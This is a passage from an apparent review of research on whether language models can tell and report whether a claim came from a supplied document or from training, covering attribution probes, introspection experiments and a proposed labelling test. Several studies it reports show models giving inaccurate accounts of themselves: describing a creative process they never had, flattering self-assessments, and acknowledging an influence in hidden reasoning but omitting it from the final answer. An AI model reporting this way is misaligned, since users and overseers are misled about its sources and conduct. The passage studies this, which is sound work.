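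These scores somewhat overstate how well the models do. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where that rule does no better than chance. On this test, the training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learnt something about whether its answer depended on the suggestion, beyond whether the two agreed. Of the 50 false credits that the researchers examined, 48 were for information that agreed with an answer the model would have given anyway, a mistake that could also occur in the France example.

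What the model learnt depended on what the training covered. When Qwen3-8B was trained on user suggestions alone, it learnt to credit either the user or nothing, so its balanced accuracy for tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four types of information carried over to some new types, such as claims of expertise, but barely to notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a model.

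Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its written reasoning, which users usually do not see. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final statements. A model can therefore report an influence correctly in its reasoning and omit it from the final statement that a user reads.

### When the document and training agree

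Yu and colleagues describe an attribution blind spot, where reading and recall produce the same answer. This is probably common, because search systems often return pages that also appear in training data, such as Wikipedia articles.

Checking whether the cited passage supports a claim doesn't show whether the model took the claim from that passage. Abbas and colleagues edited passages to establish whether each claim followed the passage or came from training, then tested a program that judges whether one text supports another. The program could not distinguish between the two kinds of claim.

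Yu and colleagues instead examined the model's internal states, using a method they call computational reality monitoring. It runs the model twice, with and without a passage, and compares the states at the last token of each run. For each of 10 to 23 layers, it reduces the difference to a single number, which measures how far the passage moved the state along a chosen direction. A simple classifier then learns to predict from these numbers whether the passage was in the training data.

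Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen passage from outside it. Suppose two training passages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two outside passages score 0.6 and 0.2. The training passage scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Across nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the method's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best likelihood baselines, which use the probability the model assigns to the passage's words, reached 0.55 to 0.60. These baselines make the method look better than it is. A classifier that read the model's internal state for the passage alone, without comparing two runs, averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method, and it beat the full method on both Llama models. Comparing runs therefore added about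 0.07 on average.

### Exposure to a document and use of it

The classifier learnt to recognise whether a passage was in the training data, not whether the model relied on its training. If a user supplies an old Nintendo report that was in the training data and a new one that was not, a model might copy the sales figures from both. A perfect detector of exposure would still separate the two reports, even though the model used its input in the same way each time. Conversely, a model might supply "Kyoto" from training while summarising the new report, because it learnt that fact elsewhere. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their method cannot certify the source of any individual answer.

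It is also uncertain how well the method detects exposure. The main test used Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training text and passages from after February 2018 as unseen text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that when a test is split by date, one can often sort the passages by judging the age of the text, without consulting the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) raises the same concern about WikiMIA, the test set that Yu and colleagues used.

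Their controls do not remove this problem. Matching passages by topic preserved most of the signal, but passages on the same topic can still come from different years. The labels are also doubtful, because the models date from 2024 and may well have been trained on Wikipedia text written after February 2018.

The method also scored 0.84 to 0.97 on extracts from books inside and outside a known training collection. On a third test set, MIMIR, it scored between 0.49 and 0.55, which is no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to MIMIR's training and outside documents coming from different collections, which they say hides the effect of exposure. This explanation is hard to accept, because a difference between collections should normally make two groups of documents easier to tell apart. Until someone explains the failure, the high scores on the other sets are weak evidence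 that the method detects exposure in general.

Removing a passage and measuring the effect on the answer can also miss a passage that supports the answer. If the model learnt the passage's content in training, that content stays in the parameters when the passage is taken out of the input, so the passage can get a score near zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity texts, then supplied six passages with each question, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the training. Four methods that score passages by their influence could not tell the two groups apart. The best was right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent.

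### Reading the source from internal states

Abbas and colleagues had a more direct label for whether a model used its passages, because their edited passages showed whether each claim followed the passages or the model's training. They compared ten ways of predicting this without editing anything. The most successful methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, and their AUCs averaged 0.79 across six models. The model's confidence with the passages present was almost useless as a predictor, because confidence in a date is high whether the date came from training or from the passages.

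Even the successful signals mainly showed what a model knew. One model was more likely to rely on training when it already knew a fact. Of the claims it could produce without the passages, 13.2 per cent came from training, compared with 2.9 per cent of the claims it could not. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at the known claims, the AUC fell to 0.65. Across all the models, more than half of the claims that the detector flagged had followed the passages, at every threshold they chose. They conclude that the detector measures what the model "knew rather than what it *used*".

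These signals came from word probabilities, and the model's internal states may contain more information. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia passages and allowed only one source for each answer. They removed names the model could already recall, so it had to answer from memory, and kept names it couldn't recall, so it had to use the passage.

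A simple probe applied to the model's state at the start of its answer scored 0.91 to 0.92 on a measure close to accuracy. The best probe reached 0.96 later in the answer, at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the words of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording could explain some, but not most, of the probes' success.

In these examples, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the passage contained the answer, without detecting whether the model had used the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions the models could answer from memory, pairing each with an unrelated passage that contained the answer's words. The simple probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. The complex probe had apparently learnt mainly to detect the answer's words. When the unrelated passages were random, the simple probe correctly attributed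 92 per cent of answers to memory, so it was not just responding to the presence of a document.

The best test of which source the model used was a set of questions where a planted false statement contradicted what the model knew, as in the Tokyo example. Both sources were available, and the answer showed which one the model had used. The simple probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on these questions, although its training data included no contradictions. Internal states therefore seem to carry some information about which source the model used, but much less than the headline score of 0.96 suggests.

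A probe should also be compared with simpler evidence, such as the text of the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can match or beat probes of internal states. That paper studied hidden knowledge rather than sources, but the same comparison would show whether a source probe detects anything that a reader could not get from the answer.

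When the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, the probe attributed 87 per cent of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually use the passage rather than memory, which may be true and fits Abbas and colleagues' finding that most known claims followed edited passages. But nobody had an independent record of the source in these cases, and the probe might have been responding to the answer's presence in the passage. Reading and recall may also both contribute to the same word, in which case neither "context" nor "knowledge" would fully describe its source.

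## Whether a model has anything like reliving to report

Tulving defined remembering as reliving an event, so a person who answers "remember" is supposed to be reporting an experience. Nobody has a test for whether a model relives anything. A model's "remember" could still indicate something else, and the value of the label depends on what that is.

### Experience, internal state or inference

Suppose a model reads the report on Nintendo, states that console sales fell, and adds that it remembers this from the document. The addition could describe any of three things:

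- **An experience.** The model relives reading the sentence about sales.
- **An internal state.** Something inside the model, such as the trace in the cache experiments, differs between claims from the document and other claims, and causes the model to credit the document.
- **An inference.** The model compares its claim with the document, finds that they agree, and concludes that the claim came from there. Anyone with the same text could do this.

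Inference is often enough to establish that the document supports a claim. But when the document and training agree, as in the Paris example, only an internal state could show which one the model used.

A sceptic might argue that the comparison with human memory fails without the experience. The argument has three premises:

1. A remember response reports that a person is reliving an event.
2. Only the reliving makes the response evidence that the event took place.
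3. A model relives nothing when it reports on its input.

If all three premises are true, a model's "remember" judgement is not evidence about its input. The first premise follows Tulving's definition, although many people seem to use "remember" to mean that they are highly confident. The third premise is plausible but unproven.

The second premise is the weak one. Students in the 1995 experiments also claimed to remember "sleep", which was not on the tape, so whatever they experienced did not show what was on it. When their remember responses were good evidence, it was because hearing a word made the response much more likely. A fuel gauge is evidence in the same way, since the level of petrol moves the needle without the gauge having to experience anything.

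Remember-know labels can therefore sort a model's claims by source if the model has an internal state that varies with the source and affects the label; nothing more is required. The sceptic is still right that a useful label would give no reason to believe that the model relives reading the document.

### Learned talk of remembering

Models learn from human writing, in which people often describe what they remember. A model may say it remembers a figure from the second paragraph because people say such things about documents, whatever its internal state.

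Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a model reporting an experience it did not have. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model replied that it had pictured elephants on the savanna, read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the wording until it felt right. The model could not read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that its description most likely imitated the way people talk about writing.

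The details make the description more convincing, but they don't make it better evidence. The same problem arose when models described images that were missing from their input. To find out whether a report has a basis inside the model, researchers need to know what caused the report.

### A causal link from state to report

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition does not require experience.

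Unlike the elephant poem, another of Comșa and Shanahan's examples meets the definition. They set the temperature of Gemini 1.0 Pro, which controls how random its choice of words is, to low or high. They then had the model write a sentence about elephants and asked which setting it had. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At the high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer. The model's judgement was not always correct.

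Any reader could have made the same guess from the two sentences, so this definition lets some inferences from text count as introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter condition, that the causal link must run inside the model and not through words it has already written. A source report must meet this condition to reveal more than a reader could work out from the text. Researchers can test for this, as in the cache experiments, by changing the model's internal state but not the text.

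### Words put in a model's mouth

Lindsey ran such a test on Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1 (2025). Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

This denial alone is weak evidence of self-access, because anyone can see that "bread" does not fit the sentence. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model may disown words by reasoning about its own character, as in "Gemini wouldn't say that", without detecting that someone else supplied them.

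Lindsey then kept the words of the conversation the same but planted the concept of bread in the model's internal states while it read the sentence, before the supplied reply. The model accepted "bread" as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. In tests with 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the matching concept at certain layers made Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to call the word an accident. Planting the concept after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

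This is the reverse of the students' error with "sleep", because Claude took a word that someone else had supplied for its own.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether someone had supplied the beginning. In five topics where it reliably detected such openings, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

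They then replaced the cache entries for the user's question with entries from a question that specifically asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight topics tested, the reverse change made the model wrongly disown an answer it had freely chosen. Changing the entries after the model had finished its answer was enough to have this effect. The model seems to store its intended subject alongside the question and compare it with the answer when asked.

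These two experiments are directly relevant to source reports because in both the model was asked who produced some words. They also resemble the cache experiments on documents, where the question's cache entries carried most of the trace. But they show only that a causal link can exist, and reports can still be inaccurate, as they often were in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment.

### Detecting a planted thought

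In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might plant a thought in its internal states and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials. When Lindsey planted nothing, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 per cent. A correct detection therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 7 (0.20 ÷ 0.03). A failure to detect is much less informative, with a ratio of about 0.8, because the model missed most of the planted thoughts.

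In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the best layer for each model, Qwen3 reported a planted thought in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported one in the 30 and 50 trials where no thought was planted.

The models were much worse at identifying the thought. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen3's 4,733 wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess its content. Asking such a model for details would reveal little about what it had detected.

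Planting a concept also made Qwen3 more likely to say yes to some absurd questions. At one setting, in 29 per cent of trials, it reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported planted thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain all of the detections, though it may explain some.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to later stages of training. It compares Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how often each version claimed to detect a planted thought. The last row shows the results for the assistant after the researchers removed an internal direction linked to refusing requests.

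| Version of Gemma 3 | Thought planted (%) | Nothing planted (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 40–42 | 42 | About 1 |
| Assistant | 11 | 0 | High, but not measurable |
| Assistant, refusal direction removed | 64 | 7 | 9 |

The first row is an example of learned talk. The model had learnt from text how someone might describe an intruding thought, and it gave such descriptions just as often when there was none. Assistant training stopped the false claims but also led the model to deny many real detections, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. A model's "I don't remember" could also be a learned phrase.

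*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) casts doubt on what the models detect. The researchers added a condition in which they left the model's internal states unchanged but told it, in the user's message, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 often reported a planted thought here too. They still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart when they could also choose "textual manipulation" as the cause. The results fit a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, and they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

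These findings bear only indirectly on source reports. A mechanism that detects unusual states might pick up a planted "bread", but thinking of Kyoto while reading about Nintendo is not unusual. A model needs a more specific signal to tell that the document does not mention the city.

### What the words alone reveal

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment much closer to source reports. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had studied conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its input, such as when the input gave Rome as the capital of France. They calculated from the model's internal states how strongly it held the stored fact and the supplied claim, and sorted each strength into one of three groups. The model then had to predict the group after seeing 30 examples. They took its success as a sign that it could inspect its own beliefs.

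Singh and colleagues trained a simple program to make the same predictions from representations of only two words, such as "France" and "Rome". It received nothing from the model's later layers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Strength to predict | Llama 3 itself | Program, for Llama 3 | Gemma 3 itself | Program, for Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | 46 | 50 | 48 | 57 |
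| Supplied claim | 54 | 55 | 42 | 50 |

The program did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues suggest that it relied on simple properties such as how common a name is, because models tend to have more information about common names. The models could have done the same, so their success is not evidence that they used information about their internal states.

The cache experiments avoid this objection, because the reports changed while the words stayed the same. They would not satisfy a further condition that Singh and colleagues set for introspection in a strong sense, which is that a model must represent facts about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely react to those states. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be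 reliable without monitoring anything as such. Such a rule would be enough to sort claims by source, provided that the quantity varied with the source.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other research tests whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. They then trained other models on the same facts about each model's behaviour. If a model had no special access to its own behaviour, the others should have predicted it as well as the model itself did.

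| Model whose answers they predicted | Llama 3.1's accuracy (%) | GPT-4o's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out what it would say and then identifies the feature in question from that answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models trained on different data may predict each other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection.

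Models that can simulate themselves might give better source reports. A model that could predict what it would have answered without the document could use that prediction to report whether the document had made a difference, which is the standard Zhou and colleagues used. But Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves when trained to predict whether pressure from a user would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

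In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested broader self-knowledge with nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had to predict such rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

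| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | With the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI systems in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. This may be partly because the other models' answers were averaged, which removes some random error. Without averaging, models' answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general.

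The models also described themselves too favourably. Given only a description of the situation, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour as 0.15 lower than those of AI systems in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models' reports about their sources could have a similar bias if crediting the document sounds more responsible than admitting to recall.

A model may be able to report the source of an answer even if it predicts its own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of a model contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across many situations, so it may have nothing to base a prediction on. But the source of one answer can leave a trace in the run that produced the answer.

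### Rating a state after the question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied models' reports of their current states. They trained probes on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters to measure four states they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. During conversations on 100 topics, they asked each model to rate these states from 0 to 9, for instance how happy it was "right now". They do not claim that the models feel anything.

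The ratings had some basis in the internal states. Pushing a state along the probe's direction changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, which Martorell and Bianchi take as a sign of the causal link in Comșa and Shanahan's definition. But the ratings were more closely related to the state after the question than to the state before it. Among the cases with a reliable positive relationship, the probe explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings when applied to the state after the question, and 2.0 per cent when applied to the state before. Asking about the length of the previous reply shifted the measured states as much as asking about feelings.

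The ratings were also not very specific, since a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A causal link can therefore exist even when a report poorly measures what the question asks about.

Asking a model about sources might disturb its state in the same way, but the question cannot change earlier cache entries, and source reports followed those entries in the cache experiments. The models in Martorell and Bianchi's experiment could also have used earlier entries, yet their ratings hardly reflected the earlier state.

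## A test that asks models to label their claims

Researchers can test whether a model's reports about its sources are informative without knowing what produces those reports. They can give the model a document, ask it to label claims as stated in it or not, and compare the labels with the text, much as psychologists check remember and know responses against the study list.

No published study appears to have run this test on claims that are familiar to the model but absent from its input, such as the one about Kyoto. The closest is *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which models answered questions with the help of five documents and cited a source for each statement. The source could be a word-for-word extract from the documents or a passage of "internal knowledge", which the model wrote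 itself and scored for how likely it was to be true.

A separate program judged whether each extract supported its statement. The table shows the percentage of extracts that did, for questions the models could answer from training. The "prompted" models were given only instructions and two examples, while the "trained" model had been trained on the format.

| | GPT-4o, prompted | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Llama 3.1 70B, trained |
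|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | 63 | 62 | 68 |
| Documents lack the answer | 44 | 46 | 62 |

Extracts supported fewer statements when the documents lacked the answer. One likely cause is that models attached facts learned in training to extracts that did not contain them. But some extracts failed because they were too short, so the figures do not show how often models attributed facts learned in training to a document.

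Shen and colleagues also measured the reverse error, in which a model presents an answer taken from a document as its own knowledge. On questions where the documents contained the answer and the model had shown no sign of knowing it, the answer still appeared in about 14 per cent of the "internal" passages from the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama and 11 per cent of those from the larger one.

### Four kinds of claim

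A fuller test would independently vary whether the document contains a claim and whether the model already knows it. The table gives an example of each combination for the report on Nintendo. The sales figure and the warehouse are invented.

| | Familiar from training | Not familiar |
|---|---|---|
| In the document | Nintendo makes the Switch console | Console sales fell by 8 per cent last year |
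| Not in the document | Nintendo has its headquarters in Kyoto | Nintendo leased a warehouse in Leipzig last spring |

A model that judged claims only by familiarity would be right about the Switch and the warehouse and wrong about the other two. It could easily avoid the error about sales by finding the sentence in the document. The claim about Kyoto is the decisive one because it is true and already familiar to the model, which has to detect that the document doesn't state it.

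Each claim should appear in both rows. Researchers can write two versions of the report, one with a sentence about the headquarters and one with a neutral sentence in its place, and show each to the model in a separate conversation. Miller and Wolford did this with "sleep" and similar words. Any difference in the labels must then come from the document, not the choice of claims.

Assigning claims to columns is harder, because researchers cannot see directly what a model knows. Brink and colleagues note that earlier studies either questioned the model or relied on how recent the information was. Questioning the model without the document works better here, since a model may not have learnt every old fact. A stricter method would be to train the model on a claim and compare its labels before and after, much as Trinh and colleagues trained models on a known set of texts. One claim could then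 fill all four cells, although a model may not treat a recently trained fact like one as well known as the location of Nintendo's headquarters.

Researchers can supply the claims or have the model write a report and label each claim in it. Supplying the claims lets them control the four cells, as in a recognition test. Labelling a report is closer to ordinary use, but it may produce more errors, because the model has already presented any claim that wasn't in the document as part of it. Similarly, the students in the 1995 study were most likely to say they remembered a lure if they had already written it down.

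### Three labels and their boundaries

The model would choose one of three labels for each claim:

- **Stated in the input.** The input contains the claim, in the same words or others.
- **Known but not stated there.** The model knows the claim from training, and the input does not contain it.
- **Neither.** The input does not contain the claim, and the model does not know whether it is true.

The second label includes the words "not stated there" because "known" alone would also fit the claim about the Switch. A claim that is both supplied and familiar gets the first label, since the labels describe what the input contains. *CiteEval* (2025) gives a similar rule to evaluators, who sort an answer's sentences by origin. A sentence counts as the model's own knowledge only if it cannot be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the question, the retrieved passages or the rest of the answer.

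Asking whether the model used the document for the claim about the Switch requires a separate question, such as "Would you have made this claim without the document?"

A sentence that contains several claims can hide an error. *CiteEval* attributes a sentence to the retrieved passages if they support any part of it. By that rule, "Nintendo, which is based in Kyoto, sold fewer consoles" would be attributed to the passages even if they supported only one of its two claims. Researchers should therefore split sentences into single claims before asking for labels.

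The instructions also have to cover inferences. If the report gives console sales of 10 million and then 9 million, it supports the claim that sales fell by 10 per cent without stating that figure. Such claims probably deserve a separate score. *GenProve* (2026) trained models to record their evidence while writing and still found a gap between their performance on simple quotation and on complex inference.

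### Establishing what the model used

Researchers can check whether a document supports a claim by comparing the two, and they know the answer in advance if they wrote the document. Checking whether the model used the document requires an experiment. The simplest is to remove the relevant passage and ask the model again.

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Zhou and colleagues generated four answers without the supplied information rather than one. They counted the information as influential if the suggested answer appeared at most once among the four, and as making no difference if it appeared three or four times. They discarded cases where it appeared twice.

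A long document has too many sentences to test every combination this way. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a shortcut. Their method removes a random half or so of the sentences, measures how probable the model's original claim is with what remains, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits an equation to the results:

log-odds of the claim ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

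The log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the claim's probability. Each v is 1 if the model had that sentence and 0 if not, and each w is the sentence's score, which is how much its presence raises the log-odds. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

These scores measure what caused a claim, which may not be what supports it. Suppose the report states that sales fell in Japan, but the model misreads this and writes that they rose. No sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite should identify the sentence the model misread.

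The method has trouble with claims that are both supplied and familiar. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Claim | Probability with its sentence | Probability without it | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console sales fell by 8 per cent | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| Nintendo makes the Switch | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.4 |

The document states both claims, but the sentence about the Switch scores close to zero because the model would have made the claim anyway. Trinh and colleagues found this effect in three removal methods, including ContextCite, whose scores for passages tended to fall after a model had learnt related material in training. ContextCite did no better than guessing (AUC 0.51) when Abbas and colleagues applied it to claims whose source they had established by editing passages.

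For familiar claims, replacing the information is therefore better than removing it, but mistakes are easy to make. Abbas and colleagues, who replaced dates, at first changed them in the passages but not in the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give a model the original year. This error roughly doubled their estimates of how often claims came from training.

A model may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model answered with the altered date but added the original and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer shows that the model read the passage, but not how it would have handled an unedited one. Models are less likely to detect small, plausible edits.

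### Scoring the labels

Suppose that a model labels 95 per cent of supplied claims and 30 per cent of familiar unsupplied claims "stated in the input". These rates are invented, as are the others in this part unless a study is named. The likelihood ratio is 3.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.30). The share of these labels that are wrong also depends on u, the proportion of claims that are unsupplied:

share wrong = 0.30u ÷ (0.30u + 0.95(1 − u))

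The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

| | One claim in ten unsupplied | Half of claims unsupplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied claims labelled "stated" | 855 | 475 |
| Unsupplied claims labelled "stated" | 30 | 150 |
| Share of these labels that are wrong | 3.4% | 24% |

The model is equally prone to mistakes in both columns, but it looks reliable in the first and unreliable in the second. If 15 to 20 per cent of claims were not supplied, as in the conversations Amani and colleagues collected, 5 to 7 per cent of the "stated" labels would be wrong.

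The label would add nothing if its likelihood ratio were about 1, as it was for remember responses to critical lures in 1995. If a model labelled 95 per cent of each kind of claim "stated in the input", for example, the label would be wrong 10 per cent of the time in the first column and 50 per cent in the second. A user who ignored the labels and believed that every claim was in the document would be wrong as often.

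The other two labels also carry information. Here is one way the same model might distribute all three.

| Label | Supplied claims (%) | Familiar unsupplied claims (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the input | 95 | 30 | 3.2 |
| Known but not stated there | 3 | 60 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

In this example, "known but not stated there" is the most informative label. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupplied, the model would give this label to 60 unsupplied claims and 27 supplied ones, so the label would be right 69 per cent of the time. A reader could treat it as a warning that the claim may be unsupplied.

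Abbas and colleagues give a rule for when such warnings are worth having. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed error cost c. A correct warning then saves c, so the average gain per warning is:

gain = precision × c − (1 − precision)

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. The gain is positive when precision is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + c). If a missed error is as bad as a false warning, more than half of the warnings have to be correct. If it is five times as bad, just over one in six is enough.

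The invented label passes easily at 69 per cent. Abbas and colleagues' detector, which looked for claims that models had taken from training instead of from the passages, never exceeded 45 per cent. Such claims were so rare that its false warnings outnumbered its correct ones. The detector was therefore worth using only when a missed error was worse than a false warning, and often it wasn't worth using even then.

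The test needs many documents as well as many claims. With 100 independent claims that are familiar but not supplied, an observed error rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Claims about the same document are not independent, because one misreading can affect several labels. For this reason, in their study of citations, Khan and Bhuyan calculated uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single claims.

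### Comparison with confidence ratings

A confidence rating is the obvious alternative to a label, but it usually measures how sure a model is that a claim is true. The claim about Kyoto is true, so it should get a high rating. Shen and colleagues asked for this kind of score, and GPT-4o's scores for its internal passages differed from the passages' actual accuracy by an average of 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the question set. Even perfectly accurate scores would not have shown whether a claim was in the documents.

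A fairer comparison would have the model rate its confidence that the document contains each claim, then test whether the label adds any information among claims with equal ratings. The ratings might also be useless on their own, as confidence was in Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test.

### Quotations and outside checkers

A stricter requirement is that the model support every claim with a word-for-word quotation from the document. A simple program can search the document for the quotation, so nobody has to trust the model's report that it is there. If the document has no sentence about Kyoto, the model has to either invent one, which the search will catch, or quote a sentence that says something else.

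*Attributable by Construction* (2026) uses such a search when summarising several documents. A model breaks each document into single claims and copies a supporting quotation for each. The program then locates each quotation, because models miscount when asked for its exact position, and drops any claim whose quotation it cannot match. A matched quotation may still not support the claim. The model also rewrites claims so that they make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with a name, and may insert the wrong name.

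In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models supported clinical claims with quotations. When a claim's quotations appeared in the source, another model judged whether they supported the claim. The table shows the percentage that passed under a strict standard and under a lenient one.

| Model | Strict, claims under 25 words | Strict, claims of 35 words or more | Strict, all claims | Lenient, all claims |
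|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.3 | 28.1 | 37.8 | 99.7 |

Nearly every quotation was relevant enough to pass the lenient standard, but many failed the strict one, probably because they supported only part of the claim. Long claims did worse with most models, and the Claude models wrote many more of them. If Sonnet 5's claims had been as short as GPT-5 mini's, its strict rate would have been about 60 per cent instead of 38.5, closing about half of the gap between them. Splitting claims should therefore improve quotations as well as labels.

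An outside checker, usually another model or program, can judge whether a quotation or passage supports a claim, but it can make the same kind of error as the model it checks. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) asked models whether pages from legal cases supported the propositions that cited them. In about two-thirds of the cases where the models wrongly accepted a page, their answers described the page's support with phrases such as "expressly states" or "directly supports".

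These assertions resemble "remember" responses to critical lures. Whether they are informative depends on how often models use the same words about pages that do support the proposition. If models use them for two-thirds of those pages too, the words provide no evidence beyond the model's acceptance of the proposition.

In some difficult cases, the proposition came with a quotation attributed to the cited authority. In 92 per cent of the cases of this kind that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the page, so a text search would have exposed the error.

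A text search would also have helped the support-checking program that Abbas and colleagues tested. In one version of the test, they gave the program only the passage that the model had cited. In 35 cases, the passages had been edited to contain a false date or number but the model had kept the original, so the cited passage did not contain the value claimed. The program still gave these claims a higher average support score (0.33) than claims that had followed the passages (0.21). It makes sense to search for exact names, numbers and quotations first, and to use a model only for questions of meaning.

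A citation without a quotation is weaker evidence, because a model may choose it after forming the answer. Wallat and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that merely mentions Berlin. In an experiment by Khan and Bhuyan, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available.

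### Training a model on the labels

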